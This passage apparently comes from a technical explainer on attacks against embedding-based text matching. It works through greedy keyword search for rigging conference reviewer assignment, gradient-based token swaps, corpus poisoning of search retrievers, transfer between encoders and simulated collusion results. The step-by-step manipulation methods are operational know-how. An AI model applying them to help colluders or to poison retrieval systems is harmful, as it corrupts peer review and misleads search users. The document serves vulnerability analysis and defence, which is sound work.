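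$$\frac{0.87 + 0.8\,t}{\sqrt{1 + 1.6\,t + t^2}} .$$

At $t = 0.5$ the cosine rises to 0.887 and the contest score from 0.66 to 0.70. At $t = 2$ the cosine drops to 0.863 and the contest score to 0.64. A moderate amount of a sticky token can therefore improve an already good guess, but a large amount makes it worse.

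## Experiments that search for the words

An attacker who can run the encoder can use a search program to score many candidate words and keep the ones that raise the similarity most. FindKeywords, which Hsieh and colleagues wrote for reviewer assignment, is a plain greedy search.

### The steps of FindKeywords

The search starts from the submission's title and current abstract, the past paper that the colluding reviewer has kept in their profile, and a limit $K$ on the number of keywords.

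1. List all the words in the title and abstract of the reviewer's paper. An optional filter removes unwanted entries, such as numbers.
2. Record the current similarity between the submission and the reviewer's paper.
3. Append each listed word in turn to the end of the submission's abstract, and compute the similarity each time.
4. Find the word that gives the highest similarity. If this similarity is below the recorded one, stop.
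5. Otherwise, add the word to the keyword list, leave it at the end of the abstract, and record the new similarity.
6. Go back to step 3 until there are $K$ keywords.

The stopping rule compares each new score with the score after the previous pick, so a keyword must either raise the score or leave it unchanged, though exact ties are presumably rare. A chosen word stays on the list of candidates, so the search can pick it again, and it can also pick words that the abstract already contains. Hsieh and colleagues want these repeats, and they instruct the language model editing the abstract to use such a word a second time.

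The invented scores below show two rounds for the gradient-clipping abstract, which starts at 0.800.

| Appended word | Round 1 | Round 2, after "manifold" |
|---|---|---|
| manifold | 0.812 | 0.815 |
| Riemannian | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| discrepancy | 0.808 | 0.819 |
| flow | 0.806 | 0.817 |
| the | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In the first round, the search picks "manifold", which gives a score of 0.812. In the second round, "discrepancy" adds 0.007 and becomes the second keyword, while "Riemannian" adds only 0.002 and drops from second place to fourth. An attacker who took the two best words from the first round would have reached 0.814 instead of 0.819. If the best score in a third round were 0.818, the search would stop with two keywords.

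The pooling derivation gives a reason for the change in order. A word with vector $w$ raises the score when $\cos(w,q) > \cos(v,q)\cos(v,w)$, where $v$ is the embedding of the edited text and $q$ that of the target. Adding "manifold" moves $v$ closer to the vectors of other geometry words. This increases $\cos(v,w)$ for "Riemannian", which raises its threshold. The threshold for "discrepancy" rises much less, because its vector is less similar to that of "manifold".

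In the full attack, FindKeywords starts from the author's abstract after an earlier step has added a sentence about the reviewer's subject. It therefore looks for words that still help once that sentence is there.

### What the search costs

If the reviewer's paper contains 150 different words, each pick takes 150 encodings (runs of the encoder), five picks take 750, and two batches of five take 1,500. The reviewer's paper never changes, so it needs only one encoding.

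Checking every combination would be impractical. There are about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ sets of ten distinct words, and more if words can repeat. At 1,000 encodings a second, scoring all the distinct-word sets would take about 37,000 years, compared with 1.5 seconds for the greedy search.

Testing words only at the end of the abstract also saves a lot of computation. A 200-word abstract has about 200 places to insert a word, and trying each word in each place would take about 300,000 encodings.

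In their instructions for reproducing their results, Hsieh and colleagues estimate that 40 complete attacks take about three hours on an ordinary eight-core processor, or two hours with a graphics card, and that the language model costs 5 to 10 dollars. That is three to five minutes and at most 25 cents per submission, including the added sentence and all the automatic editing. When the reviewer has to keep ten papers in their profile, the estimate on an ordinary processor rises to about 12 minutes per attack, probably in part because the word list is longer.

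### From a list of words to an abstract

FindKeywords returns words that raised the score when appended in a row after the abstract's last sentence. Nobody could submit that text, so someone has to work the words into the abstract's sentences, where they may affect the score differently. This is one reason the editor tried several drafts for each keyword in the hand-edited attacks.

In the automatic version, the language model inserts a whole batch at once. It may also reject a word as too technical for the abstract, which creates a further problem, because the search chose each word on the assumption that the earlier ones would be present. Suppose the language model rejects "manifold" in the example above. The search passed over "Riemannian" because it added little to "manifold", but "manifold" is no longer there, so "Riemannian" might now be worth more than "discrepancy". (The language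 model would probably reject "Riemannian" as well.)

Working in batches limits this damage. The second search starts from the edited abstract, which has the accepted words in their real positions and leaves out the rejected ones. Each pick takes 150 encodings whatever the batch size, so ten batches of one word would also take 1,500. But they would need ten rounds of editing instead of two, and the language model could spoil the text in any of them.

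Hsieh and colleagues got their best results with two batches of five keywords and five versions of the added sentence. This fits the argument for splitting the keywords into batches, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the split and how much from the other settings.

The attack keeps whichever version of the abstract scored highest, including the version without any keywords, so a bad batch can't lower the score. But it doesn't keep track of rejected words, so the second search can return them again and waste part of its batch unless the attacker filters them out.

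### Picks that the search cannot take back

A greedy search never removes a word it has chosen, so a good first pick can rule out a better combination. This can happen even in the simplified encoder from the pooling derivation, where the word vectors are fixed and the embedding points in the same direction as their sum. Suppose the text's own vectors sum to $(0,0,2)$, the target points along $(1,1,1)$, and the candidate words are $A = (1,1,-0.5)$, $B = (2,0,0)$ and $C = (0,2,0)$.

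| Words added | Sum of the vectors | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 2) | 0.577 |
| A | (1, 1, 1.5) | 0.980 |
| B | (2, 0, 2) | 0.816 |
| C | (0, 2, 2) | 0.816 |
| A and A | (2, 2, 1) | 0.962 |
| A and B | (3, 1, 1.5) | 0.907 |
| A and C | (1, 3, 1.5) | 0.907 |
| B and C | (2, 2, 2) | 1.000 |
| A, B and C | (3, 3, 1.5) | 0.962 |

Greedy search picks $A$ and then stops, because adding any second word lowers the score. It never tries $B$ and $C$ together, although that pair matches the target perfectly.

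The loss in this example is only 0.02, even though the added vectors are about as long as the whole text's sum. In an abstract of 200 tokens, ten added words make a much smaller difference. When changes are small, the effects of the words nearly add up, and if they added up exactly, the greedy choice would be the best one. Greedy search should therefore come close to the best possible score in the simplified encoder. This is less certain in a real encoder, where attention can make words interact more strongly.

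### When greedy search has a guarantee

There is a mathematical condition under which greedy search can't do very badly. Let $f(S)$ be the gain from a set of changes $S$, with $f(\emptyset) = 0$. The function is submodular if a change never helps more when it comes on top of a larger set:

$$f(X \cup \{x\}) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(Y \cup \{x\}) - f(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \text{ and } x \notin Y .$$

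If $f$ is submodular and extra changes never reduce it, a greedy search for $m$ changes achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The reason is that the $m$ changes in the best set could together close the whole gap between the current gain and the best one. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close $1/m$ of the gap by itself, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After $m$ picks, the remaining gap is at most

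$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m \le \frac{1}{e}$$

of the original. For five picks, it is at most $0.8^5$, or 33%, so the search is sure of 67% of the best gain.

*Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2019) proves that this condition holds for two kinds of text classifier. The attacker replaces words to raise the classifier's output for a chosen label. Finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

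The first classifier is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words. The proof requires non-overlapping windows and non-negative weights in the last layer, and it allows only replacements that don't lower the response of any filter. The second is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a hidden state. For this network, the proof requires positive weights, a hidden state that is a single number, and an activation function that never decreases and flattens out as its input grows. The classifiers in the paper's experiments are less restricted, and one has 512 hidden units.

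Neither proof covers an encoder such as SPECTER, a cosine score, or inserted words. The three-word example shows that the cosine can break the condition even in the simplest encoder. In the 2019 proofs, the attacker may leave some of the permitted changes unused, so a larger set is never worse. Under the same rule, adding $C$ to $\{A\}$ gains nothing, because the attacker does best to use $A$ alone. Adding $C$ to $\{A, B\}$ gains 0.02, because the attacker can switch to $B$ and $C$. Since $C$ adds more to the larger set, the gain is not submodular and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. Greedy search still achieves 95% of the best gain in this example.

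### Greedy search compared with other searches

Without a guarantee, the best evidence on greedy search comes from comparing it with more thorough methods. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for attacks that replace words to make a classifier mislabel a text. Every search had the same permitted replacements, unlike in many earlier comparisons. The table gives results for a BERT classifier with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. "Queries" is the average number of times a successful attack ran the classifier.

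| Search | Yelp reviews: success | Queries | Film reviews: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, fixed word order | 54.3% | 238 | 54.0% | 40 |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 59.4% | 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 65.8% | 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 | 65.6% | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 65.4% | 2,078 |

The ordinary greedy search tries every permitted replacement at every position, keeps the best one and repeats. A version that takes less compute first ranks the words by how much the classifier's output changes when each is deleted, then goes through them once in that order. Beam search keeps the eight best texts after each round instead of one. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation each keep 60 edited texts, change them partly at random, and combine the more successful ones.

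Greedy search did well for the number of queries it used. On the film reviews, beam search had a success rate about 6 percentage points higher than greedy search but needed over four times as many queries. The genetic algorithm was usually a poor choice, since it beat beam search in only one of 15 comparisons and used more queries in 11. Across the experiments, particle swarm optimisation needed about six times as many queries as beam search for an average improvement of 1.2%.

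Beam search over keywords would find some of the combinations that FindKeywords misses. In the three-word example, keeping two candidates would be enough, because they would be $A$ and either $B$ or $C$, and the next round would find the perfect pair. A beam of width eight takes 150 encodings in the first round and 1,200 in each later one, so two batches of five keywords would take 9,900 encodings instead of 1,500. Someone with the weights could still easily run that many. A determined attacker might therefore do better than FindKeywords, which Hsieh and colleagues describe as one simple strategy among many possible ones.

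Yoo and colleagues think their results may mean that attacks on transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, are approximately submodular. The small advantage of the thorough searches is consistent with this, but it could also arise if many texts are either easy to attack with any method or impossible to attack with the permitted synonyms.

In the texts that every method attacked successfully, beam search changed the fewest words, a benefit that success rates don't measure. On Yelp reviews with another source of synonyms, it changed 3.2% of the words, compared with 3.4% for ordinary greedy search and 6.9% for greedy search with deletion ranking. An author who must explain every odd word in an abstract might value a shorter list of keywords more than a slightly higher score.

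### The gradient shortcut

FindKeywords can test every candidate because it uses only the words of the reviewer's paper. Searching over every token the encoder accepts takes far more computation. In sentence-t5-base, for example, ordinary text can produce about 32,000 different tokens, so trying each one in each position of a 50-token passage would take 1.6 million encodings for a single pass.

HotFlip, the attack on news classifiers by Ebrahimi and colleagues, replaces most of this testing with an estimate. Let $s$ be the score, $e_t$ the input vector of the token at some position, and $e_w$ the vector of a possible replacement. For small changes, the score behaves almost like a straight line, so

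$$s(e_w) - s(e_t) \;\approx\; (e_w - e_t) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} s .$$

The gradient $\nabla_{e_t} s$ measures how fast the score changes as each number in the input vector changes. After one backward pass, the attacker can estimate the effect of any replacement at any position with a dot product. The same formula works for whole words and for HotFlip's single characters. To insert a word, the attacker can insert a neutral placeholder and then search for its best replacement.

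For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, the placeholder's vector is $(0,0)$, and the gradient there is $(0.03, -0.01)$. If the vector for "manifold" is $(0.5, 0.1)$, its estimated gain is $0.015 - 0.001 = 0.014$. If the vector for "Riemannian" is $(0.4, -0.3)$, its estimated gain is $0.012 + 0.003 = 0.015$. The exact gains in the first round of the earlier table were 0.012 for "manifold" and 0.011 for "Riemannian". The estimate identifies both useful words but ranks them in the wrong order, so computing the exact gains of the top few words is still worthwhile.

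The estimate can be much worse than this, because it describes the score only near the current vector, and the vectors of two different words may be far apart. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* tested how much this matters by attacking a convolutional classifier in three ways, each using the same synonyms and changing up to 20% of the words.

| Dataset | Exact greedy search | Gradient estimate alone | Gradient to choose positions, then exact scores |
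|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

Using the gradient alone was fast but worked badly. The combined method uses the gradient to find the five positions where the classifier is most sensitive, then scores combinations of replacements at those positions. It took about a quarter as long as the exact search and succeeded more often.

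The combined method beat the exact search, even though it uses an estimate, partly because it changes up to five words at a time and so can find replacements that work only together. The paper gives another reason. The classifier used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so its output varied slightly from run to run. A search that changes one word at a time can accept a change that only appears to help because of this noise. An encoder normally runs without dropout and gives the same text the same score every time, so the combined method's advantage over FindKeywords would probably be smaller there.

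The gradient therefore offers little to an attacker with 150 candidate words. It is useful when the attacker can use any token and doesn't care how the text reads.

### Passages built to match many queries

Attacks on search systems often don't have to preserve the meaning of an original text. In corpus poisoning, for example, the attacker plants new passages in a search collection so that they appear in the results for many queries. Because these passages have no original, the attacker can use the gradient estimate to fill them with whatever tokens raise the score.

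Although the attacker wants to match many queries, the search needs only one target vector. Scale the embeddings of $m$ queries to length 1 and call their mean $\bar q$. If $p$ is the embedding of the planted passage, its average cosine similarity to the queries is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos(p, q_j) = \|\bar q\|\,\cos(p, \bar q) .$$

The best possible passage points along $\bar q$, and its average similarity is then $\|\bar q\|$. This limit depends on how close together the queries are. If the average cosine between two different queries is $c$, then

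$$\|\bar q\|^2 = \frac{1}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)c .$$

For 100 queries, no passage can have an average similarity above 0.33 when $c = 0.1$, or above 0.90 when $c = 0.8$. An attacker who can plant several passages would do better to group similar queries and build a passage for each group.

This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found that encoders with crowded embeddings were more vulnerable to planted passages on MS MARCO. But genuine documents also score higher in such an encoder, so a planted passage with a similarity of 0.90 can still rank below them. The formula limits the score an attacker can reach but does not determine the passage's rank.

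Some retrievers score passages by dot product instead of cosine. The attacker can then also gain by making the passage's vector longer. Doubling the vector's length without changing its direction doubles the passage's score for every query where that score is positive.

Li and colleagues compared older BERT-style retrievers with newer ones built from large language models, and gave the attacker the weights of each. The newer retrievers were more resistant to planted passages, especially when they had been trained to follow a task description placed before the query. This is encouraging, but there may still be harmful passages that the search method wasn't good enough to find, for example because the gradient estimate is less accurate in a larger network. Other attacks optimise the passage as a set of continuous vectors instead of swapping tokens, and they might find passages that a token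 search misses.

### Do the words work on another model?

Everything so far assumes that the attacker searches for words using the same encoder as the system. If the operator keeps the encoder secret, the attacker has to search with another model and hope that the words also work on the system's encoder.

A simple statistical model helps to explain when this should work. Suppose that a word's gain on the first encoder is $g_1 = c + a$ and its gain on the second is $g_2 = c + b$. The part $c$ comes from what the two encoders have in common, such as the link between "manifold" and geometry, while $a$ and $b$ are quirks of each encoder. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the quirks are equally large on both encoders, the expected gain on the second encoder is

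$$E[g_2 \mid g_1] = \rho\, g_1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{\operatorname{Var}(c) + \operatorname{Var}(a)} .$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, words that gain 0.04 on the attacker's model would gain 0.02 on average on the other model. A reviewer who needs 0.03 to reach the top five would usually fall short. $\rho$ should depend mainly on where the candidate words come from. Words from the target text have a meaning that any good encoder has to represent, so they should transfer fairly well. Strings of unrelated tokens should transfer badly, because most of their gain comes from one encoder's quirks.

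Li and colleagues tested such strings under the hardest conditions for an attacker, with no access to the target retriever. They built passages to attack one retriever and planted them unchanged in the collection of another, where they were largely ineffective.

The winner of the Kaggle contest had a similar problem with two versions of the same encoder and had to replace the end-of-text marker with "lucrarea".

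Preset words, by contrast, have worked on many models without any search. Tamber and Lin showed this with a query's key terms, and Karmakar and colleagues with single words. Neither experiment strictly tests transfer, because the researchers had not fitted the words to a particular model. But both show that words related to the target can help on models the attacker has never used.

These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the experiments used different kinds of text. The measures also differ, but that doesn't explain the failure, since Li and colleagues used the looser one. They counted a success if any one of several planted passages reached the top 20, while Tamber and Lin required a particular passage to reach the top five.

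The negative result covers only attackers with no access at all. An attacker who can see a system's rankings can use them to choose between drafts or train a substitute model that imitates the system. Li and colleagues cite several black-box attacks on search systems, so keeping the weights secret does not rule out an attack.

The words that FindKeywords selects fall between these cases. They come from the target paper, which should help them transfer, but the search picks them by their scores on SPECTER, so some were probably chosen because of SPECTER's quirks. Hsieh and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which the second version of SPECTER had similar vulnerabilities to the first. They don't say whether the same words worked on both versions, and a new search on the second version would also make the vulnerabilities look similar.

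Their published abstracts and code would make a transfer test fairly easy. A researcher could score the edited abstracts against the same reviewers with a different encoder and compare the ranks. The baseline would have to be each abstract with the added sentence about the reviewer's subject but without the keywords. That sentence changes the abstract's content, so its effect should transfer to any reasonable encoder and could hide the keywords' failure to transfer.

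## Simulations of conference reviewer assignment

An inserted keyword affects a conference only if it changes who reviews the paper. That depends on the rival reviewers, how the software combines scores, and what else the colluders can control. Two studies have tested this by simulating a conference. Hsieh and colleagues attacked SPECTER's embeddings, and an earlier study attacked a system based on word counts.

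### The simulated conference

Hsieh and colleagues reconstructed the lists of papers and reviewers for NeurIPS 2023 from public records. They downloaded the accepted papers, took the reviewers' names from the conference website, and looked up each name on OpenReview. After dropping people with no public papers and names that matched several profiles, they had 3,218 papers and 7,900 reviewers. The same procedure for NeurIPS 2022 gave 2,671 papers and 6,634 reviewers. They tuned the attack on the 2022 data, as real colluders could.

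Each test pairs a paper with a reviewer who starts at a chosen natural rank for that paper. Hsieh and colleagues drew 300 random pairs at rank 101 and 100 pairs at each of ranks 20, 501 and 1001. Reviewers at rank 1001 are still in the top 13% of the pool, but they generally work on a different topic from the paper's.

### What the reviewer and the author do

The attack has three parts, one for the reviewer and two for the author.

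Many conferences let reviewers choose which of their past papers the software will use, so that honest reviewers can steer it towards their current field. The colluding reviewer deletes every paper from their profile except the one most similar to the submission. Some platforms also let reviewers add a publication by typing in any title and abstract. That could make the attack stronger, but the simulations didn't use it.

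The author then adds a sentence about the theme of the remaining paper. In the automatic version, a GPT-4 model from early 2024 writes a sentence near the start of the abstract saying that the work was inspired by that theme. Hsieh and colleagues chose this format because the model otherwise tended to write false claims that the submission used the reviewer's algorithms. The attack keeps the highest-scoring of five versions, or the original abstract if that scores higher.

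In one example, the submission connects a language model to models that process images, and the reviewer's paper is about robots that search an unfamiliar place for an object. The edited abstract mentions this kind of robot navigation as an application. With the trimmed profile, this edit moved the reviewer from rank 101 to rank 1 without any keywords.

Finally, the author inserts up to ten keywords in two batches of five, which FindKeywords selects from the reviewer's paper. The title stays the same because Hsieh and colleagues suspected that changing it would be more likely to make honest reviewers suspicious.

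### Success rates

The table shows how often all three parts combined moved the reviewer into the top ranks. A language model did all the editing except in the last row.

| Natural rank | Pairs | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 101 | 300 | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| 501 | 100 | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| 1001 | 100 | 48% | 63% | 67% |
| 101, edited by a person | 25 | 76% | 92% | 92% |

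Attacks succeed less often when the reviewer starts further down the ranking, but even from rank 1001 almost half put the reviewer first. The starting score may also matter. From rank 1001, attacks put the reviewer in the top 5 for 74% of pairs in the highest quarter of natural scores for that rank and 58% of pairs in the lowest quarter. The standard errors are 9 and 10 percentage points, so this gap could be due to chance.

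For the human-edited attacks, Hsieh and colleagues kept the first 25 random pairs on topics they knew well enough to judge the abstracts. The editor rejected anything incoherent or inconsistent with the paper, but could add up to three sentences on the reviewer's theme and try ten versions instead of five. Editing stopped once the reviewer ranked first among the 2022 reviewers, so most of the abstracts received fewer than ten keywords.

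Of the 25 reviewers, 19 finished first and 23 in the top three. The mean manipulated rank was 2.08, so the other two must have averaged between 10th and 13th. Human supervision therefore did not noticeably weaken the attack, although the extra sentences and versions may have made up for the stricter rules. With only 25 attacks, a difference of 10 percentage points from the automatic version could easily go undetected.

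### How much of the success comes from keywords

The 93% top-5 rate from rank 101 combines the effects of the trimmed profile, the added sentence and the keywords. Hsieh and colleagues also measured the effects of the reviewer's part and the author's part separately. The table gives the top-5 rates from rank 101 when the software scores each reviewer by averaging over the papers in their profile.

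| | Original abstract | Edited abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0% | 32% |
| One paper in the profile | about 40% | 93% |

The zero follows from the design, because every reviewer starts at rank 101. Trimming the profile alone also improved the mean rank from 101 to below 25. A reviewer can do this without the author's help and without leaving a trace in the submission.

The two parts strengthen each other. If they worked independently, they would together succeed in about $1 - 0.6 \times 0.68 = 59\%$ of cases. The actual rate is much higher, probably because the edits work better when the profile contains only one paper. With a full profile, the edited abstract has to move closer to ten papers at once.

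The edited abstracts contain both the added sentence and the keywords, so the table still doesn't isolate the effect of the keywords. For that, Hsieh and colleagues ran another test on 50 pairs from rank 101, with the profile trimmed but no added sentence, and varied the number of batches and the number of keywords per batch. The success rate rose with the total number of keywords, so the keywords, or the editing needed to insert them, evidently had an effect beyond that of the trimmed profile.

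For the same total number of keywords, adding them in several small batches worked better than adding them in a few large ones. This supports the idea that the search works better when it chooses later keywords based on how the earlier ones fitted into the abstract. But the language model also rewrites the text once more for each extra batch, and the attack keeps the version with the highest score, so some of the advantage may come from having more versions to choose from. With 50 pairs, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so small differences between settings could be due to chance.

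They also tested the added sentence without keywords. Success generally rose with the number of versions, though each additional version helped less. Since every version had the same task, this gain comes from differences in wording and from selecting the best result.

### Mean and maximum aggregation

Trimming a profile helps only if the software averages over the reviewer's papers. In the invented example below, one of a reviewer's ten papers has a similarity of 0.88 to the submission, and the other nine have 0.78. The author's edits raise the similarity to the closest paper by 0.03 and to each of the others by 0.01.

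| | Mean, original abstract | Mean, edited abstract | Maximum, original abstract | Maximum, edited abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten papers | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Closest paper only | 0.880 | 0.910 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

When the software averages similarity over a reviewer's papers, trimming the colluder's profile to the best paper raises the colluder's score by 0.09, far more than the edits do, while rivals are still scored on the average of their full profiles. Trimming changes nothing when the software takes the maximum, because the other nine papers already have no effect on the score.

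The edits, however, have more effect under the maximum, because they need to bring the abstract close to only one paper and the full gain of 0.03 counts. To measure this difference, Hsieh and colleagues ran the automatic attack with full profiles under both methods, using 100 pairs from rank 101 for each.

| Score aggregation | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Mean manipulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
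| Mean | 13% | 24% | 32% | 18.2 |
| Maximum | 20% | 40% | 49% | 9.4 |

The top-5 rates differ by 17 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. In their published instructions for rerunning the comparison with 20 pairs per method, Hsieh and colleagues suggest doubling the sample if the difference isn't convincing.

In this comparison, the mean is safer than the maximum, but the comparison applies only when reviewers cannot trim their profiles. When they can, the top-5 rate under the mean rises from 32% to 93%. Under the maximum it should stay near 49%, since trimming doesn't change the score. A conference that switched from the maximum to the mean and still allowed one-paper profiles could therefore make this attack easier.

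Hsieh and colleagues take their one-paper results to indicate the danger under both methods, because a reviewer's maximum over a full profile is at least as high as the score from any one paper in it. That is true of the colluder's score, but the maximum also raises the rivals' scores. The 49% is better evidence for conferences that use the maximum, which Hsieh and colleagues say is generally preferred because it has given more accurate matches.

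In a conference abstract, *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah also tested a minimum profile length under the mean. They chose 100 pairs from rank 101 in which the reviewer had at least ten publications, and required the reviewer to keep the closest one, two, five or ten papers. Attacks succeeded less often as the required number rose, and with ten papers only 19% reached the top five.

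This rate is lower than the 32% in the comparison of aggregation methods, even though the reviewers kept their full profiles in both tests. This is probably because the comparison included reviewers with fewer than ten papers, and an abstract can move an average of three papers more easily than an average of ten. The gap is only about twice its standard error, though, so chance may also have contributed.

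### Practising on last year's reviewers

Because colluders don't have this year's list of reviewers, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether last year's list is a good substitute. They ranked each colluding reviewer among the 2022 reviewers and among the 2023 reviewers, using the same edited abstract both times.

The Spearman correlations between the two sets of manipulated ranks were all above 0.8 for starting ranks 101, 501 and 1001. Spearman correlation measures how well two lists agree on order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

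A high correlation doesn't mean that the ranks are equal. The 2022 pool was smaller, so a reviewer would usually rank slightly better in it. If the two pools had the same mix of expertise, fifth place among 6,634 reviewers would correspond to about sixth place among 7,900. Colluders could allow for this if they kept editing until they had a comfortable lead.

The attacks edited by a person are a more practical test because the editor used only the 2022 ranking to decide when to stop. Three quarters of the reviewers still ranked first in 2023. This suggests that the previous year's ranking is a useful guide for a colluder at NeurIPS, where the reviewers probably cover much the same fields from year to year. The ranking would be harder to predict at a conference that had recently changed its subject or drawn on a new group of reviewers.

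### An earlier attack on word counts

In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) attacked Autobid, an older kind of matching software that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy used in 2017 and 2018. They chose it because it is open source and follows the design of the Toronto Paper Matching System, which many conferences have used but whose code is not public.

Autobid reads the whole submission, reduces words to their stems (so that "attacker" and "attackable" count as the same word), and counts them. A topic model then turns the counts into a mixture of topics. The model learns the topics from the reviewers' papers by finding words that tend to occur together. The score of reviewer $r$ for submission $x$ is the dot product of their topic mixtures:

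$$b_{r,x} = \theta_r \cdot \theta_x .$$

Suppose there are three topics, the submission's mixture is $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the reviewer's is $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$. The score is $0.07 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.24$. If the author changes enough words to shift the submission's mixture to $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$, the score rises to 0.38.

The simulated conference used the 165 reviewers of the 2022 symposium, with 20 papers each, and 32 of its accepted papers. Each paper went to the five reviewers with the highest scores. The attacker tried to bring in a reviewer from ranks 6 to 10, remove one of the original five, or do both. Eisenhofer and colleagues left out reviewers ranked below tenth because assigning a paper to someone far from its subject would look suspicious.

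The difficulty is that an author edits sentences, while the model sees only word counts. A new reference, for example, adds the word the attacker wants but also the authors' names and the rest of the title. The attack therefore alternates between the counts and the text:

1. Count the words in the submission.
2. Search for changes to the counts that would produce the desired reviewers.
3. Edit the paper to make these changes as closely as possible.
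4. Count the words again, including any unintended changes.
5. Repeat the search from the new counts until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit, usually eight rounds.

The attack succeeded 77% of the time with one round, even when the attacker could hide text in the PDF. More rounds raised this to 100% on the same targets.

The search looks for words that are typical of the chosen reviewer but not of closely ranked rivals. FindKeywords instead uses only the similarity to the colluding reviewer's paper. A better attack on embeddings could also use last year's rivals, favoring words that most raise the colluder's score relative to theirs. The success rates that Hsieh and colleagues report may therefore underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve.

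### Hidden text and visible text

Eisenhofer and colleagues succeeded in 99.7% of their attacks when they could hide text in the PDF. To get one reviewer assigned, they had to add or remove about 704 words, or 9% of an average paper. To choose all five reviewers, they had to add or remove 5,968 words.

Visible edits were much less effective. The attacker could add up to 30 references, replace 25 words with synonyms, make 20 spelling mistakes, and insert about ten chosen words in sentences written by a language model. Within these limits, 41% of attacks succeeded, and with limits four times as high, 67% did. Both figures are averages over all three goals and exclude targets that needed more than 1,000 changed words.

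A colluder would not normally have the conference's topic model. Training such a model involves chance, so even two models trained on the same papers can give different rankings. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore trained eight substitute models on papers by the committee's members and searched for edits that worked on all of them. About 80% of these attacks succeeded on the real system, even when the substitutes were trained on entirely different papers by the same reviewers. But the median number of changed words rose from 1,990 with one substitute to 7,556 with eight, nearly the length of an average paper. A colluder could make that many changes without ruining the paper only by using hidden text.

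### What changed with embeddings

Hsieh and colleagues moved reviewers past almost 100 rivals with one sentence and at most ten keywords, while Eisenhofer and colleagues needed hundreds of words to move a reviewer past five rivals at most. The two studies used different conferences, goals and methods, so this difference does not establish that embeddings are far easier to manipulate.

Part of the difference, however, comes from how much text the software reads. If the added sentence has 25 words, the sentence and ten keywords total 35 words, about 18% of a 200-word abstract, compared with the 9% that Eisenhofer and colleagues changed. The trimmed profile also accounted for much of the effect in the later study, and the earlier study had no equivalent.

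Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that topic models resist small changes better than neural networks, but their evidence about the networks comes from attacks on text classifiers. Neither study ran both matching systems on the same papers and reviewers with the same limits on editing, which a fair comparison would require.

Systems based on word counts were already vulnerable to keywords used in another sense, because they treat "manifold" the same way whether the sentence is about geometry or a large increase. An encoder has the information it would need to tell the two senses apart, but the worked example from Hsieh and colleagues suggests that SPECTER doesn't use this information well enough to prevent the attack.

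Embeddings made the attacker's preparation easier. Autobid trains a new model for each conference, and the attacker has to guess what it learned. SPECTER's weights are public, which removes that guesswork and leaves the list of rival reviewers as the main unknown.

The attack on embeddings is also easier to deny, because it doesn't depend on hidden text. In the SPECTER simulations, every change to the submission was visible in the abstract.

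### What the simulations leave out

A top-5 similarity doesn't guarantee an assignment, because the conference has to share reviewers among thousands of papers. Suppose a colluding reviewer and a rival can each take one of two papers. The colluder scores 0.92 on the target submission and 0.95 on the other paper, while the rival scores 0.91 and 0.80. The colluder ranks first for the target, but the software assigns it to the rival because that gives a total similarity of $0.91 + 0.95 = 1.86$, compared with $0.92 + 0.80 = 1.72$ if the colluder gets it.

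Hsieh and colleagues did not model limits on reviewer workload, but Eisenhofer and colleagues did in an additional test. They gave each paper five reviewers and each reviewer at most ten papers, with 200 to 1,000 competing submissions. The attack succeeded slightly less often as the number of submissions grew, but an attacker could compensate by aiming for a larger lead over the rivals. This suggests that workload limits reduce the success rate without stopping the attack, although the test used a topic model and a much smaller conference than NeurIPS.

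Conflicts of interest can help the colluder by removing rivals ranked above them. But the attack fails, however high the similarity is, if the colluder has a declared conflict with the authors, perhaps as a recent co-author. Hsieh and colleagues paired papers and reviewers at random, whereas real colluders know each other and may be more likely to have such a conflict. Real colluders may also work on closer subjects, and so start from a better rank than many of the simulated pairs.

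The simulations also leave out bidding. Hsieh and colleagues argue that bids could only help colluders, since the colluding reviewer can bid for the target paper. Honest reviewers may bid for it too, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Organisers can't count on bids to expose the colluders either, since Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings from Paper Bidding* that popular existing tools could not effectively detect collusion from bids alone.

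The reconstructed list of reviewers is also incomplete, because Hsieh and colleagues removed everyone they couldn't match to a single profile with public papers. If the list had included these people, some colluders would have faced more rivals and ranked slightly lower. Even a successful attack places only one friendly reviewer on a panel of three to six, so it doesn't ensure that the paper is accepted.

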